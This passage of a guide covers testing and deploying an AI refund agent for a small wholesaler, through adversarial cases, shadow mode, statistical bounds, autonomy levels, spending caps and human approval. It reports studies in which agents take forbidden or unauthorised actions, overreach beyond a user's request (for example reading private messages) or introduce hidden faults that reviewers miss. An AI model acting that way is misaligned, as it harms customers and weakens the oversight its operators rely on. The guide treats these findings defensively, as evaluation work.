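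TACT-Bench provides some evidence for repairs of this kind. Fixed checks in ordinary code, run before any action that changed a record, reduced the share of conversations with forbidden or unauthorised actions from 17.3% to 8.4%. They never permanently blocked a correct action in the legitimate conversations. A second model that read the whole conversation reduced the share further, to 6.6%, but it permanently blocked a correct action in 8.1% of legitimate conversations. The fixed checks couldn't catch violations visible only in the conversation, such as sending a reset link to an address that the customer had just said they could no longer use. For refunds, fixed checks should come first, and staff should handle requests that depend on what the customer says.

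The failed case then becomes a regression test to check that the fault hasn't returned. The wholesaler should rerun the whole collection of cases whenever it changes the instructions, the policy, a tool or the model, and whenever the supplier updates the model.

Passing the original case again proves little about the repair, so staff should also write roughly six new variants with the same underlying problem but different wording, amounts and excuses. The owner can use three while working on the repair and keep the other three unseen until the repair is finished. If the agent passes the first three and fails the others, the repair probably covers only particular wordings. The legitimate twin, here a late claim that staff really had approved, also needs another run because a clumsy repair would block it.

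### When to stop

No number of adversarial cases can show that the last fault is gone, so the wholesaler needs a stopping rule, and should write it down before testing starts. A sensible one has four conditions:

1. Every critical or serious fault on the list has a case and a twin, and the agent passes both in five runs out of five.
2. The agent passes the unseen variants for every fault that the owner has repaired.
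3. The tests catch the copy of the agent with a known fault.
4. Two people who didn't write the cases each spend two hours trying to make the agent fail, in separate sessions, and find no new critical or serious fault.

If either person finds a critical fault, the owner repairs it and someone else holds another session. The five runs and two hours are judgements, and a firm with larger payments should require more. If testers still find critical faults in the same action in a third round of sessions, the owner should leave that action to staff. New minor faults can go on a list for later, since the effort of looking for more would soon outweigh the harm they cause.

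## Running the agent in shadow mode

Synthetic and adversarial cases can expose faults in the wholesaler's agent, but they can't show how often it would fail on next week's emails. In shadow mode, the agent works on each live request while staff handle it as usual, and none of the agent's actions take effect. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* recommends this stage for medical AI because live data have the real mix of cases, which older data may lack. Each new request also gives the wholesaler a fresh test case, and because every request is included, disputes are no longer overrepresented.

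### Setting up the test

1. Copy every refund request to the agent as it arrives, with its attachments. If staff choose which ones to copy, they will probably leave out the messy ones. Missing attachments matter too. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of Alibaba's customer service, a language model and human graders sometimes labelled a chat differently because the log lacked a screenshot or a reply.
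2. Let the agent read but not write. It needs its own login, which can open orders, delivery records and photographs but can't change them. Stand-ins replace the payment and email tools and record what the agent tried to do. Telling the agent not to pay anyone isn't enough, because it might do so anyway.
3. Save the agent's proposed action before staff decide. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to automating work on software projects, advises storing each prediction when the system makes it instead of reconstructing it from logs later. If the agent runs after staff have finished, it may find their refund in the order record and copy it.
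4. Hide the proposal from staff. Someone who sees a plausible "refund £36" may accept it without opening the order, and the agent would then appear to be right because staff had trusted it.
5. Have staff record their decision, the amount, the card and a one-line reason, in the same form as the agent's proposal.
6. Where the two differ, have a colleague label them A and B at random and remove the names. The owner then decides from the policy and the records which is right, if either is.

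The common form in steps 5 and 6 keeps the agent's writing style from revealing which answers are the agent's. The owner should grade the agent's full reply to the customer separately.

*Better Bill GPT* (2025) used a stricter design to compare language models with people who check legal invoices. The people and the models worked independently from matching instructions, and a separate team reviewed every invoice to establish the right answers. A 12-person firm can't spare a team for this, but its owner can grade 15 refunds a week.

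The first week will probably expose faults in the set-up, such as photographs that don't reach the agent. After fixing these, the owner should freeze the instructions, tools and model version, and count only later cases towards the failure rate. Similarly, *READY or Not* (2026) sets a rule for when people should review or take over an agent's work, freezes that rule, and then tests it on held-out cases.

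The owner should also write down in advance what result would be good enough. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents route work, recommends this and suggests reporting results separately for each type of work, because a good average can hide a type that the agent handles badly.

### Previewing actions and testing real writes

The wholesaler counts it as a failure if the agent writes to the customer before confirming that a payment went through, but shadow mode blocks the payment tool, so there is no payment to confirm. If the stand-in tool returns an error, the agent may try again or pass the case to staff. If it returns a success message, the agent will check the payment records and find nothing. The owner can therefore grade the agent's decision to pay, but not what it does afterwards.

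Testing the later steps requires a safe place for the agent to write, such as a copy of the order database and the payment company's test mode, which moves no money. GitHub calls a preview of proposed actions "staged" mode and uses "shadow evaluation" for real writes to a safe target. Others use "shadow mode" for previews, so a firm should ask a vendor which of the two its product offers.

According to GitHub, a preview is usually enough when the main risk is a bad decision. The safe copy is for faults in how the agent writes to the records, such as missing permissions or duplicate actions. In the earlier case of two hotel employees who report the same broken box, an agent in preview may propose a refund for both reports because its first refund never reached the records. Only a test that actually writes the first refund to the records can show whether the agent would notice it.

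The copy also has to match the real records before each new case. Otherwise it will accumulate refunds that staff refused and lack the ones they paid, and the agent's search for earlier refunds will return wrong results. The duplicate test needs the agent's first refund to stay in the copy, so the owner should run that test separately with a prepared pair of emails.

Staff may also correct a refund days later. The owner should record who or what made each change and why, since a change by the accounts software is not evidence that the original decision was wrong.

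### How long it takes

The waiting times given earlier were for all requests together. A claim about one kind of request takes longer, and the last column shows the wait for a kind that makes up a fifth of the total, or three requests a week:

| Claimed failure rate, at most | Clean cases needed | Wait for all requests together | Wait for one kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 4 weeks | 20 weeks |
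| 1% | 299 | 20 weeks | Nearly 2 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Nearly 4 years | 19 years |

Four weeks is a reasonable wait, and 20 weeks may be acceptable for a firm in no hurry. The longer waits are impractical.

Koch and Wellbrock call shadow mode "the most important discipline" in their 90-day plan for a small firm's first agent. They allow 25 days for building the prototype and running it in shadow mode. Even if the wholesaler spent all 25 days in shadow mode, it would see only about 54 requests. If the agent handled them all correctly, the upper bound on its error rate would be 5.4%. That is enough time to reveal missing data and fragile connections between systems, which is much of what they want from shadow mode, but too few requests to support a claim that the error rate is much below 5%.

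The count should include only cases where the correct answer is known. If a customer has changed their mind, the correct refund depends on whether the goods come back, and the owner may not know that for another two weeks.

### What shadow mode cannot show

Once the agent's action differs from what staff did, shadow mode can't show how the case would have continued under the agent. Suppose a café reports two crushed cartons but sends no photograph. Staff know the café and refund £28 at once, while the agent proposes asking for a photograph. The agent's proposal follows the policy, but the café never receives the request. It might have sent the photograph, sent one of the wrong box, or switched to another supplier. If the café writes again, it will be replying to staff, so the agent will receive an email that doesn't follow from its own proposal.

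The owner can grade the agent's first action in such a case but should not count the case as complete. If 15 of 60 requests end with a question from the agent, only 45 are complete. If all 45 are clean, the upper bound is 6.4% instead of 4.9%, and it applies only to requests the agent can settle without asking a question.

Medical researchers have the same problem. According to *AI as an intervention*, a silent trial (the medical name for shadow mode) can measure an early result correlated with the outcome doctors care about. For refunds, the early result is a correct decision, and the outcome is whether the customer gets the right money and keeps ordering. The paper also recommends off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate what would have happened under different decisions. This works only if people sometimes made those decisions. If staff have always refunded that café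 without a photograph, there are no records of what happens when they ask for one.

A few weeks of requests will also miss rare and seasonal ones. If one request in a hundred is of a certain kind, there is a 55% chance that 60 cases include none. A test in March doesn't measure how the agent handles requests in December, when the wholesaler's customers may order large quantities of glasses and return what they didn't need.

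### When staff and the agent disagree

Staff are sometimes careless, and sometimes follow a habit that the policy has replaced, so a disagreement with their decision is not always a failure by the agent. Before the software company Vercel automated part of its code review, it examined how people were doing the job. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change) reports that reviewers had approved over half of the changes without a comment and 18% of them in under five minutes.

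Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, shows that treating past decisions as correct answers can be very misleading. An agent for home-care agencies decides whether to offer each available shift to each caregiver. Wang trained a smaller model on some of the agent's recorded decisions and compared the two on 880 others not used in training. They disagreed on 77. Scoring against the recorded decisions would have counted all 77 as errors by the small model. A professional scheduler, who didn't know which model had made which decision, sided with the small model in 48 of them and with the original agent in 29.

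Cases on which the two sides agree need checking too. The scheduler also graded 115 cases where the models agreed, and after weighting, Wang estimated the small model's accuracy at 88.8%, or about 99 errors in the 880 decisions. Only 29 of those errors were among the disagreements, so both models made the same mistake in the other 70 or so. The small model had learned from the original agent, so the two were more likely to share mistakes than a refund agent and staff would be. The labels also came from one scheduler, and both models ran on old records. Still, the owner should grade all 15 of the week's cases, not just the disagreements.

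Wang also ran the original agent again on 150 of its own cases, and it made the same decision only 72.7% of the time. The wholesaler should therefore decide in advance to count only the agent's first run on each live case. Otherwise someone may rerun a case after a bad result and keep the better answer.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent and staff disagree on 6 of 60 requests, and the owner finds the agent right in four and staff right in two. This doesn't show that either side is better, because if each were equally likely to be right, the agent would be right in at least four of the six 34% of the time. With six disagreements, the agent would have to be right in all of them to show that it was better. If it continued to be right in two-thirds of them, it would need about 30 disagreements, which at this rate would take 300 requests, or 20 weeks.

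The agent was wrong at least twice in 60 cases, which gives an upper bound of 10.1% on its failure rate. Staff were wrong at least four times, and the firm may never have measured their error rate before. That rate can help the firm decide how good the agent has to be, though it doesn't excuse the agent's mistakes.

Some disagreements will be over cases the policy doesn't cover. The agent should have passed these to staff, so it failed if it paid or refused. The owner should add a rule to the policy, and if that changes the agent's instructions, later cases will be tests of a new version.

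### Kinds of request that have not come up yet

Shadow mode can also give a rough idea of how much variety the wholesaler hasn't seen. Suppose staff sort 60 requests like this:

| Kind of request | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Damage, with a photograph | 21 |
| Short delivery | 12 |
| Change of mind | 9 |
| Wrong item | 6 |
| Claim after 30 days | 4 |
| Damage, without a photograph | 2 |
| Expired card; replacement wanted instead; credit already promised by phone; order split over two deliveries; goods from a discontinued range; claim from a customer's accountant | 1 each |

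The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next request will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of cases seen. Here, 6 kinds were seen once in 60 cases, so the chance is roughly 10%. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Six of the 60 cases are each the only one of their kind. If someone had seen every case but one, the remaining case would therefore have been new to them six times out of 60. The next request is in much the same position as that remaining case, which is why this works.

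With only six such kinds, the estimate is rough, and the true chance could easily be 5% or 20%. The estimate also depends on how finely staff divide the requests. Nearly every request will be new if they treat each product as a separate kind, and none will be if they use only "refund" and "no refund". Two requests should count as different kinds if they need different rules or checks, and the owner should settle the categories before looking at the agent's results.

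If the agent handled all 60 requests correctly, the 4.9% upper bound on its failure rate already covers future requests of every kind, as long as the mix stays the same, so the 10% doesn't have to be added to it. The 10% still helps to show where the remaining failures could be. If the agent failed on half of the requests of new kinds and no others, its failure rate would be about 5%, which 60 correct results can only just rule out. The six kinds that appeared once give some evidence of how it handles unfamiliar requests, but even if it got all six right, the upper bound on its failure rate for such requests is 39%.

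If each request has a 10% chance of being a new kind, the owner can expect one or two new kinds among next week's 15 requests. The owner can use the six examples to write more test cases, and should check that the agent usually passes unfamiliar requests to staff.

### The danger of starting again

Suppose the wholesaler wants 59 clean cases and the agent fails on case 40. The owner decides it was bad luck, resets the count to zero and carries on. If the owner does this after every failure, even a bad agent will eventually pass, because with enough cases it will get 59 in a row right by chance.

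For an agent with failure rate p, the average number of cases before it gets r correct in a row is

((1 − p)^(−r) − 1) / p

With p = 5% and r = 59, this is about 390 cases. These are the averages for three agents:

| True failure rate | Average cases until 59 clean in a row | Time at 15 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81 | 5 weeks |
| 5% | 392 | 6 months |
| 10% | About 5,000 | Over 6 years |

The test should pass an agent with a 5% error rate only 5% of the time. If the owner restarts the test after each failure, that agent has a 32% chance of passing within 12 weeks and is certain to pass eventually. The owner would then report 59 clean cases and a 4.9% upper bound on the error rate, and nobody could tell from those 59 cases that anything was wrong.

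Switching to a more lenient rule after a failure is a milder version of the same mistake. If an agent that fails on 5% of cases can pass by any of the three earlier rules (no failures in 59 cases, one in 93 or two in 124), its chance of passing rises from 5% to 9.3%.

Testing should start again after a repair, because the earlier results describe a different version. But each new version is another chance to pass by luck, so the test has to get stricter each time. One way is to allow a 2.5% risk of a lucky pass for the first version, half of that for the second, half again for the third, and so on, which keeps the total risk from exceeding 5%. For a claim of at most 5% failures, the first version then needs 72 clean cases, the second 86 and the third 99. The first version needs 13 more cases than a single test at 5% risk would. They take less than a week, a small delay in exchange for being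 able to repair the agent as often as necessary.

### Checking results as they arrive

Three weeks into the test, the owner will want to look at the results, and should, because a critical failure is a reason to stop at once. Looking early does no harm if it can only lead to rejecting the agent. It is riskier if the owner can also approve the agent early or extend a test that it has just failed.

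Sequential tests solve this by setting a standard of evidence that holds however often the owner checks the results. Abraham Wald developed an early one during the Second World War. It is easiest to explain with Chen and Weng's imaginary gambler, who bets against a claim at fair odds. Here the claim is that the agent fails on 5% of requests, and the gambler believes the true rate is 1%.

A clean case is 0.99/0.95 = 1.042 times as likely with an agent that fails 1% of the time as with one that fails 5% of the time, so each clean case multiplies the gambler's money by 1.042. A failure is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 times as likely, so each failure leaves the gambler with a fifth of the money. The agent passes when the money reaches 20 times the starting amount. If the true failure rate is 5% or more, the chance that the agent ever passes is at most 5%, even if the owner checks after every case for years.

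This protection costs some extra cases:

| Failures so far | Cases needed, with the number fixed in advance | Cases needed, with a look after every case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |

Collecting the extra cases takes one to two weeks, but the owner doesn't have to choose between the three rows before the test begins. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% will always pass eventually, after about 120 cases on average.

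The drawback is that a bad guess by the gambler can delay or prevent approval of a good agent, though it can't make a bad agent more likely to pass. For example, an agent with a 3% failure rate is also good enough to approve, but with these bets it has only about an even chance of ever passing, because each failure costs the gambler so much money.

A confidence sequence extends this from one claim to all of them. The gambler bets separately against every possible failure rate, and at any moment the upper bound is the highest rate against which the money hasn't yet grown 20-fold. The owner can quote the latest bound each Friday and stop whenever it is low enough. With the same guess of 1%, the bounds are:

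| Result so far | Bound for a single look | Bound valid at every look |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 40 | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| 0 failures in 60 | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| 1 failure in 60 | 7.7% | 9.4% |
| 0 failures in 100 | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 1 failure in 100 | 4.7% | 5.6% |

The wholesaler should probably use the sequential version, because someone will look at the results every week whatever the plan says. Giving up about one percentage point is a reasonable tradeoff for a method that allows for those looks. All of this applies to a single frozen version of the agent, so the count still restarts after a repair.

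### What firms and hospitals have reported

Published numbers from business agents in shadow mode are very scarce. The closest example is Vercel's code-review system, which uses a language model to label each proposed change as high or low risk. During what Vercel calls the silent phase, the model labelled every change while people went on reviewing as before. The team spent about three weeks rewriting the model's instructions to reach the accuracy it wanted. At over 400 changes a week, the model labelled at least 1,200 cases in that time. The wholesaler would need 80 weeks to collect that many. Engineers could see the labels, so the phase wasn't quite silent.

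The detailed results come from the live phase, when low-risk changes no longer needed a reviewer. People merged 671 of these changes without review and later reversed none. Vercel gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the reversal rate, from the two-sided Wilson interval, and the exact one-sided bound is 0.45%. People still chose to review another 513 low-risk changes and later reversed two of them. If those two reversals had fallen at random among all 1,184 changes, both would have been in the reviewed group 19% of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

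The two groups may also have differed from the start, since engineers decided which changes to have reviewed. And a reversal is a narrow measure of failure, because a small fault can stay in the code without anyone reversing the change. The wholesaler would have a similar problem if it counted only the refunds that customers complained about. But Vercel's team took the easily copied step of writing down, before starting, what would end the experiment, including a reversal rate above three times the usual 1.7%.

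Salesforce tested its own customer support agent in a small live launch instead of shadow mode. In the first week it offered the agent to 10% of logged-in users, which produced fewer than 150 conversations, and staff read them all. The launch could show how customers reacted to the agent, which shadow mode can't, but any mistakes reached real customers.

Hospitals have more experience with shadow mode. *The silent trial* tested a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney has an obstruction. The model's AUC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen infant with an obstruction than to one without. The AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than chance. The new patients had a different spread of ages and a different balance of left and right kidneys, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these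 changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

A refund agent could fail the same way if its test photographs were all ordinary image files but customers sent theirs inside PDFs. The researchers were also right to use new patients after the repair. But one dramatic example doesn't show how often such drops happen, and a model that scores images is much simpler than an agent that acts.

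Even in medicine, the evidence is limited. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that qualified. Most reported technical scores such as AUC. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against patients' actual conditions, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The reviewers found no formal guidelines for running such trials, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a later review, also concludes that the method isn't yet standardised.

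*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* counted 103 studies that relied mainly on benchmarks, 38 that used simulations and 30 that used past patient data, but only six pilot deployments. A small firm that carefully recorded 60 shadow cases, including every disagreement and how the owner settled it, would have better evidence about its own agent than anything published.

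## Deciding what the agent may do alone

The wholesaler's owner can let the agent draft replies, prepare refunds for someone to approve, or pay refunds itself, and can choose one arrangement for a £28 refund and another for a £2,000 one. The evidence from shadow mode only has to support what the owner lets the agent do next.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have long ranked machines by how much they do without a person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risks of a company's own agents, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only watch the agent and switch it off.

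The ladder that Koch and Wellbrock propose is aimed at small and medium-sized firms. It runs from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (full autonomy), which they advise most such firms not to start with. For refunds, the levels in between would look like this:

| Level | What the agent does | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers, summarises or drafts | Drafts a reply, which staff edit and send |
| 2 | Prepares a decision | Recommends "refund £28" with the order attached, and staff make the payment |
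| 3 | Uses tools with a person's approval | Fills in the payment, which goes out when staff approve it |
| 4 | Handles standard cases and escalates the rest | Pays small refunds to the original card and passes other requests to staff |

Koch and Wellbrock recommend levels 2 to 4, with level 4 only after the firm has seen stable results. They argue that a firm should give an agent more autonomy only when it strengthens its controls. A firm that stops approving each refund therefore needs better monitoring, spot checks and ways to undo mistakes. Close supervision was normal in 2025. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

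The owner should choose a level of autonomy for each group of actions with similar consequences. A single level for the whole agent would have to be strict enough for its most dangerous action, and staff would spend their time approving trivial ones. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. Software then blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person, including actions nobody anticipated.

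### What 60 clean cases allow

Suppose four weeks of shadow mode give 60 clean cases. In 58, the customer wanted an ordinary refund to the original card, for £40 on average. In the other two, the customer wanted a large refund to a different bank account, for £2,000 on average. The policy reserves such requests for staff, so the agent passed them on. The owner had also asked it to record what it would have decided itself, and it was right both times. Could the agent take over both kinds of refund?

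For each class, the owner can calculate the expected loss if the failure rate is as high as the upper bound:

expected loss a year = cases a year × upper bound × average loss per failure

| | Ordinary refunds | Refunds to a different account |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cases | 58 | 2 |
| Upper bound on the failure rate | 5.0% | 78% |
| Cases a year | 754 | 26 |
| Average amount | £40 | £2,000 |
| Failures a year at the bound | 38 | 20 |
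| Expected loss a year at the bound | About £1,500 | About £40,000 |

The owner can reasonably let the agent pay ordinary refunds, with a cap, but should leave large refunds to staff, because two correct decisions are almost no evidence that the agent handles them reliably. Pooling all 60 cases and applying the resulting 4.9% bound on the error rate to the large refunds would have put the expected loss at about £2,500, a sixteenth of the proper figure.

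The calculation assumes that every failure loses the whole refund. That assumption is too pessimistic for ordinary refunds, since some failures would be wrong refusals or small errors in the amount. It's more realistic for money sent to a stranger's bank account.

We can be at least 90% confident that both 95% bounds hold. Calculating each bound at 97.5% raises that to at least 95%. The bounds then rise to 6.2% and 84%, and the losses to about £1,900 and £44,000, which doesn't change the decision.

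An expected loss is also an average over many years at that failure rate, so a single bad year could cost more. One refund to a different account might be for £6,000. Failures can also come in bunches, for example if a software fault pays every refund twice for a week or a fraudster finds an excuse that works. The owner needs protection against such losses that doesn't depend on knowing the failure rate.

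### Caps, delays and reversible actions

Putting the rule of three (an upper bound of roughly 3/n) into the loss formula shows how much evidence a class needs:

clean cases needed ≈ 3 × cases a year × average loss per failure / acceptable loss a year

If the owner would accept an expected loss of £1,000 a year on ordinary refunds, the agent needs about 91 clean cases, and it has 58. The owner could wait another two or three weeks for more cases or reduce the loss from each failure. Suppose that 54 of the 58 refunds were under £100, with an average of £33, and that the firm can recover half of the money the agent pays out wrongly.

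| Controls | Cases a year | Average loss per failure | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's £250 limit only | 754 | £40 | 91 |
| A £100 cap on each refund | 702 | £33 | 70 |
| The cap, with half of the money recovered | 702 | £16.50 | 35 |

With both controls, the 54 clean cases are more than enough. The owner should choose the cap for business reasons, preferably before the test. If the agent had failed on a £110 refund and the owner then set the cap at £100 to exclude that case, the remaining clean record would be misleading.

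A cap on the weekly total limits the damage from bunched failures. Ordinary refunds come to about £580 a week, so the payment tool could stop at £1,000 and leave the rest to staff. If someone reads the list of payments every Friday, no fault in the agent can cost more than £1,000 before a person has a chance to notice it. This limit requires no evidence about the agent, only a test that the tool enforces it. A separate limit for each order stops customers from splitting a large claim into several small ones.

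A delay helps only if a person or program checks the payment during it. The wholesaler could hold refunds until the next morning and have a short program compare them with earlier payments overnight. This would catch most duplicates, but not a refund for goods that arrived intact.

Whether staff can reverse a payment depends on its form and on the customer. They can take back a credit on a regular customer's account, or deduct an overpayment from the next order, but they are unlikely to recover a bank transfer to a stranger. They also have to discover the mistake first, and few customers will report that they received too much. The table therefore assumes the firm recovers only half of the money.

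Messages are harder to take back than credits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its technology. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But about half of the actions came from software engineering, whereas a refund agent sends an email in almost every case. The wholesaler can reduce the risk of a wrong email by having ordinary code fill in the amount and payment date from the payment record, so that the agent can't promise a refund that doesn't exist.

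The owner's decisions could look like this:

| Action class | Who acts | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opening orders, delivery records and photographs | The agent alone | It changes nothing |
| Asking for a missing photograph or order number | The agent alone | An unnecessary question costs little |
| Refunds under £100 to the original card | The agent alone, up to £1,000 a week | 54 clean cases and a limited loss |
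| Refunds from £100 to £249.99 to the original card | The agent, with approval | Mistakes cost more, and approving one a week takes little time |
| Refusing a claim | The agent, with approval | A wrong refusal may breach the customer's rights |
| Refunds of £250 or more, or to any other card or account | Staff, using records that the agent collects | Large losses and almost no evidence |

Dividing the work further leaves each new class with less evidence. On their own, the four clean refunds of £100 or more give an upper bound of 53%. If the agent follows the same steps for a £150 refund as for a £40 one, it's reasonable to apply the 5.0% bound to both, with only the amounts differing. Refunds to a different account need their own class because they require an identity check and attract fraudsters.

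### The cost of too much caution

Suppose an ordinary refund takes staff ten minutes and their time costs £20 an hour. Each refund that the agent handles then saves £3.33. The agent is worth using in a class if its failures cost less than that on average:

break-even failure rate = saving per case / average loss per failure

For ordinary refunds, the break-even rate is £3.33 / £40, or 8.3%. The 5.0% bound is well below that, and the time saved is worth about £2,500 a year. For refunds to a different account, the break-even rate is 0.17%. Showing that the agent's error rate is below 0.17% would take about 1,800 clean cases, or 69 years of requests, and the time saved would be worth less than £90 a year. The calculation leaves out the agent's running costs and the annoyance to customers, but including them would not justify automating refunds to a different account.

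The owner might instead require evidence that the failure rate is at most 1% before the agent pays any refunds. That would take 299 cases without a failure, or about 17 more weeks, during which staff would spend about £800 of their time on refunds the agent could probably have handled. The wait would add little, because the firm could collect similar evidence after launch with the caps in place.

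Staff make mistakes too. Suppose the owner's grading shows that they got two of the 58 ordinary refunds wrong, which is 3.4%, or about 26 mistakes a year. That rate isn't comparable with the agent's 5.0%, which is an upper bound. The upper bound for staff is about 10%. Two mistakes are too few to show whether staff or the agent is more accurate, but the owner now knows roughly how often staff get refunds wrong. Many firms don't have a baseline like this. Only 39% of the respondents in Pan and colleagues' survey had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the job.

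The comparison has limits, because an agent can repeat the same mistake in every similar case, while mistakes by staff are often more scattered.

### When the agent passes on doubtful cases

An agent that can hand difficult requests to staff doesn't need to decide every request correctly. Suppose two agents would each get 8 of 100 requests wrong if they decided them all, and each hands 20 to staff. The first identifies difficult requests well, and its 20 include 7 of the 8 it would have got wrong. It fails on one of the 80 it keeps, or 1.3%. The second chooses its 20 no better than at random, so it fails on six or seven of the 80 it keeps, and its failure rate is still about 8%.

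The failure rate that matters for the firm's money is therefore the one among the cases the agent keeps. The share it hands over determines how much work is left for staff. A test that forces the agent to decide every case measures neither. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At the wholesaler's volume, the difference would be about 75 reviews a year.

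Hand-overs also reduce the evidence. If the agent had handed over 10 of the 58 ordinary requests, its clean record would cover 48 decisions, and the upper bound on its failure rate for those would be 6.1%. If the owner later tells it to hand over fewer cases, the old results don't cover the cases it newly decides alone, which are probably harder.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts a system as behaving reliably when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. But the reliability tests described earlier found that even recent models often can't tell which tasks they got wrong, so the wholesaler should use fixed rules as well as the agent's own reports of uncertainty. The agent must hand over a case if the records conflict or if the policy doesn't mention that kind of request. It should pass on the records it found and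 the reason it stopped, so that staff don't have to start again.

Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed combine both ideas. A model judge gives each answer a confidence score, and experts review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample is meant to catch wrong answers that received high scores.

### How much human approval is worth

At the middle level, approval, a person checks each refund before it goes out, so a record of correct refunds reflects the reviewer as well as the agent. Suppose the agent gets 10% of its proposals wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of those. Only 2% of refunds go wrong, and there's a 30% chance that 60 in a row will all be right. If the owner decides from such a run that the agent is ready and removes the reviewer, the failure rate rises from 2% to 10%.

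The firm should save the agent's first proposal in every case and grade that. If a member of staff changes £36 to £28 before approving the refund, the proposal counts as a failure even though the customer received the right amount. The owner should also grade a random sample of the proposals that staff approved unchanged, because reviewers miss mistakes.

Recent experiments suggest that they miss a lot. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject actions proposed by an agent. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. In one example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoice data into a file and asks to send that. The file name and the recipient both look fine. Each group of 20 people saw a different amount of information:

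| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

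Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The figures may overstate how well real reviewers would do, because half of the requests were unsafe and participants had good reason to be suspicious. Someone approving refunds might see one bad proposal in 50.

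In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Some of these approvals were hardly mistakes. For example, 88% of this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, they approved 32% of the overreaching actions.

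Another group in Yan's study first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence (spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private data). They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. This group blocked less overreach than the people who had set no rules, although Yan recruited some of its members later, so the comparison isn't fully random. An owner who marks every kind of consequence "ask" will still have to make the decisions later, one at a time and in a hurry.

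A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught an agent's mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault without any visible sign. The participants fixed only 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Most had checked the work, but often only in general ways, such as rerunning an example that couldn't reveal the fault. One faulty program ignored refunds when totaling a customer's charges. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error.

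The same study suggests that alertness fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it's weak evidence. More encouragingly, the share of hidden faults that people fixed rose from 28% to 51% after feedback on the first round.

A better display may not make human review more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new design helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. People may also be less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions if doing so takes extra work, as happened in an experiment with 2,784 participants described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

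People who receive too many requests for approval may stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often approval works. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure instead of growing trust.

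Anthropic interprets reduced approval more favourably, as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Newer users of its coding agent let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic's interpretation may be right, but the data don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

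None of these studies involved staff approving refunds for their own firm, and their results vary too widely to estimate the wholesaler's catch rate. The owner could measure it by slipping one deliberately wrong proposal a week into the pile, with the payment tool set to block it. If staff catch all 13 in a quarter, the upper bound on the share they miss is 21%.

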